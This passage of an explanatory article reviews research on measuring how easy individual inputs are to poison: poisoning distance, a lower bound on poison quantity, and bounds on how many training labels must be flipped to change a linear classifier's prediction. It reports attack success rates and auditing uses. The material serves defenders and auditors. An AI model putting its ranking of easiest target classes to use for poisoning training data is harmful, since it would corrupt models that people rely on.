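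The two versions of the paper report conflicting results on TinyImageNet. In the 2025 version, low-EPA pictures were easier to attack in all four combinations of attack and target class. In the revision, they were harder to attack in three of the four. The researchers attribute the failure in the revision to underfitting, because TinyImageNet has only 500 training pictures per class and the networks' predictions were erratic during training. The 2025 test used only four pictures in each group, so its result was not strong evidence. A defender with many classes and few pictures of each should not rely on EPA.

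### Poisoning distance: how far the weights must move

EPA and DPS give a picture one score, whichever class the attacker wants. Poisoning distance gives it a separate score for each possible target class. It starts from a clean network with weights w and measures how large a single training step would make the network assign picture x to target class a:

δ = the smallest η > 0 for which f(x; w − ηg) = a, where g = ∇ℓ(x, a; w)

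Here f(x; w) is the prediction of a network with weights w on input x, and ℓ(x, a; w) is its loss on x if the label were a. The gradient g is the rate at which that loss changes with each weight, so subtracting ηg from the weights, where η is the step size, moves the network towards predicting a. A larger δ suggests a harder attack. For example, if a step of 0.09 is enough to change the prediction for a stop sign to "speed limit" but changing it to "warning" takes 0.12, an attack towards "speed limit" should be easier.

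The program doubles the step until the network classifies the picture as a, then repeatedly halves the range. This takes 1.3 seconds for all nine possible target classes of a CIFAR-10 picture. Unlike EPA, the calculation needs no training data or training runs, although Xu and colleagues averaged δ over eight clean networks to make it steadier.

### A lower bound on the amount of poison

Another way to judge the difficulty is to ask how much poisoned data would produce the altered weights, w′ = w − δg. Xu and colleagues use a bound from Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*:

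τ = max(⟨w′, G⟩ / W((c − 1)/e), 0)

G is the average gradient of the loss over the clean training data, computed at the weights w′. ⟨w′, G⟩ is the sum of each weight times its entry in G. The number of classes is c, and e is about 2.718. W is Lambert's function, so W(x) is the number u for which u × eᵘ = x. With ten classes, W((c − 1)/e) is about 1.10.

The bound follows from the condition that training settles only where the clean and poisoned examples' gradients cancel out. If P is the average gradient over the poisoned examples and ε is their number divided by the number of clean ones, then

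G + εP = 0, and so ⟨w′, G⟩ = −ε⟨w′, P⟩

Lu and colleagues prove that −⟨w′, P⟩ cannot exceed W((c − 1)/e), whatever the poisoned examples look like, so ε must be at least τ. If ⟨w′, G⟩ is 0.022 in a ten-class model, τ is 0.02, and the attacker needs at least two poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones. In a deep network, the proof applies to the weights of the last layer, and meeting the bound does not guarantee that the attack works. Xu and colleagues print the divisor as W(c − 1/e) instead. In a ten-class model, this would make every τ smaller by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged.

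The bound applies to only one set of altered weights. An attacker can aim for any set that misclassifies the picture, and another set might take less poison. A high τ therefore suggests that the picture is hard to attack, but it doesn't guarantee that a smaller attack would fail.

### Which target class is easiest

To test both measures, Xu and colleagues used average attack success to find the hardest and easiest target classes for each true class. Both measures should be larger for the hardest class. The researchers left out 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of picture and target class because at least one clean network already assigned the picture to the target class. The table shows five of the ten true classes, with the hardest target class first in each cell.

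| True class | Attack success | δ | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | 57% / 74% | 0.119 / 0.105 | 0.24% / 0.19% |
| Ship | 67% / 93% | 0.119 / 0.085 | 0.34% / 0.23% |
| Dog | 91% / 98% | 0.115 / 0.102 | 0.10% / 0.25% |
| Cat | 92% / 99% | 0.093 / 0.095 | 0.05% / 0.04% |
| Horse | 69% / 87% | 0.106 / 0.137 | 0.08% / 0.12% |

Each measure ordered the two target classes correctly for eight of the ten true classes, and both were wrong about horses. Random guessing would get at least eight right about 5% of the time. The values also varied a lot between pictures of the same class. For planes, the standard deviation of δ was 0.03 to 0.04, while the difference between the two target classes was only 0.014.

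Another test compared target classes for the same picture. On average, the class with the smaller δ was easier to attack, and success rates differed more when δ differed more. The measures also separated pictures with similar EPA scores better than EPA did. But these results are averages over many pictures, so they do not show how often the class with the smallest δ is the easiest to attack for a given picture.

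### From a vulnerable class to a class hint

An auditor worried about one input can rank the possible target classes by δ and use the ranking as a class hint. For the stop sign above, "speed limit" would come before "warning". Xu and colleagues suggest a similar approach for sensitive inputs, such as one person's face, in which a defender computes δ and τ for the likely or dangerous target classes. If the risk looked high, a person would check the model's answers or investigate the training data.

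They computed the measures on clean networks and compared them with the success of their own attacks, but did not test such a hint on poisoned models. Once an attack has worked, the finished model gives the attacker's answer without any further step, so δ for that class is practically zero. An auditor who knows the picture's true class can see the error without computing δ. The tests also excluded backdoors, so they give no evidence that δ could guide a search for a trigger.

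An attacker may also pass over the easiest target class, because attackers choose a class for what the error achieves. At a 1% poisoning rate, attacks on planes succeeded 57% of the time even with the hardest target class, so an attacker who preferred that class would have little reason to switch.

None of the four measures shows that anyone has attacked the model. EPA, for example, comes from clean training runs, so it is the same whether or not the supplier's data was poisoned. But EPA can help an auditor interpret an error. If a finished model misclassifies the car with an EPA of 0.03, the error is weak evidence of an attack, since clean networks got this car wrong about 97% of the time during training. An error on the car with an EPA of 0.999 is more suspicious, because clean networks got that car wrong only about once in 800 answers. This means a successful attack is hardest to distinguish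 from an ordinary mistake on the pictures that are easiest to poison. A mystery shopper who already trains clean reference models could calculate EPA from the same training runs.

### Counting labels in a linear classifier

Another measure of vulnerability is the number of training labels that a prediction depends on. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can change only the training labels of a two-class linear classifier.

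They define robustness, r, as the fewest training labels an attacker must change so that some linear classifier fits all the resulting labels and gives the chosen input the attacker's class. Suppose each input is a single number, with training examples of class A at 1, 2 and 3 and of class B at 6, 7 and 8. An attacker wants an input at 1.5 classified as B. Changing the labels at 2 and 3 to B allows a boundary between 1 and 1.5, and no single change is enough, so r is 2. In a set of handwritten digits, Gupta and colleagues found a 0 that a linear classifier could classify as a 4 after two training labels were changed from 0 to 4.

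Finding r exactly is hard for large training sets. Gupta and colleagues prove that deciding whether r is below a given number is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their program, RobustRange, calculates a lower and an upper bound instead:

- For the lower bound, it divides the training set into parts, finds the fewest changes for each part exactly and adds them up. A classifier that fits the whole changed set also fits every part, so the total cannot exceed r.
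- For the upper bound, it adds many copies of the chosen input with the attacker's label and trains an ordinary classifier. If that classifier gives the attacker's answer, changing every original label it disagrees with would be enough.

They ran the program on 15 datasets. The table shows the average bounds for five of them, and how often the classifier gave the attacker's answer after they changed the labels found for the upper bound and retrained it.

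| Task | Training labels | Lower bound | Upper bound | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 0 or 4 | 1,404 | 0.03 | 11 | 17% |
| Letter D or O | 1,335 | 0.68 | 38 | 55% |
| Pullover or shirt | 10,800 | 0.01 | 1,390 | 98% |
| Loan decisions | 11,200 | 111 | 3,548 | 93% |
| Income from census data | 80,136 | 87 | 2,542 | 33% |

The bounds are often too far apart to be useful. The average lower bound was below one label in 11 of the 15 datasets, and a lower bound of zero is no use to a defender. But for 5% of the test inputs in the census data, the lower bound was above 500.

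Even an exact value of r can differ from the number of labels a real attacker needs to change. The changed labels are consistent with a classifier that gives the attacker's answer, but training may produce a different classifier. That probably explains why the attack on handwritten digits worked only 17% of the time. The definition can also overstate the difficulty of an attack because it requires the classifier to fit every label. If no linear classifier fits the original data, r includes errors that training would make without an attack.

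A rival method, IP-relabel, illustrates the second problem. It uses knowledge of how the victim trains the model to search for label changes that alter the trained model's prediction. On the loan data, it found a solution for 60% of the test inputs, with an average of 42 changes, compared with RobustRange's upper bound of 3,548. However, classifiers trained on its changed labels gave the attacker's answer only 46% of the time. RobustRange always found an upper bound, and its changes succeeded more often than IP-relabel's in 12 of the 15 datasets.

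The study covers only linear classifiers, but these include the new last layer that developers often train on the outputs of a large, fixed network to adapt it. For several of the datasets, Gupta and colleagues ran texts through a pre-trained language network and used its outputs as the classifier's inputs.

An auditor who has the training data can use this method to produce a short list of labels to check. Gupta and colleagues suggest that someone who receives an unfavourable decision, such as a refused loan, could ask for the few labels that might have changed it and contest the decision if any are wrong. A wrong label on the list would be evidence of a fault in the data, but it could be an honest labelling mistake rather than poisoning.
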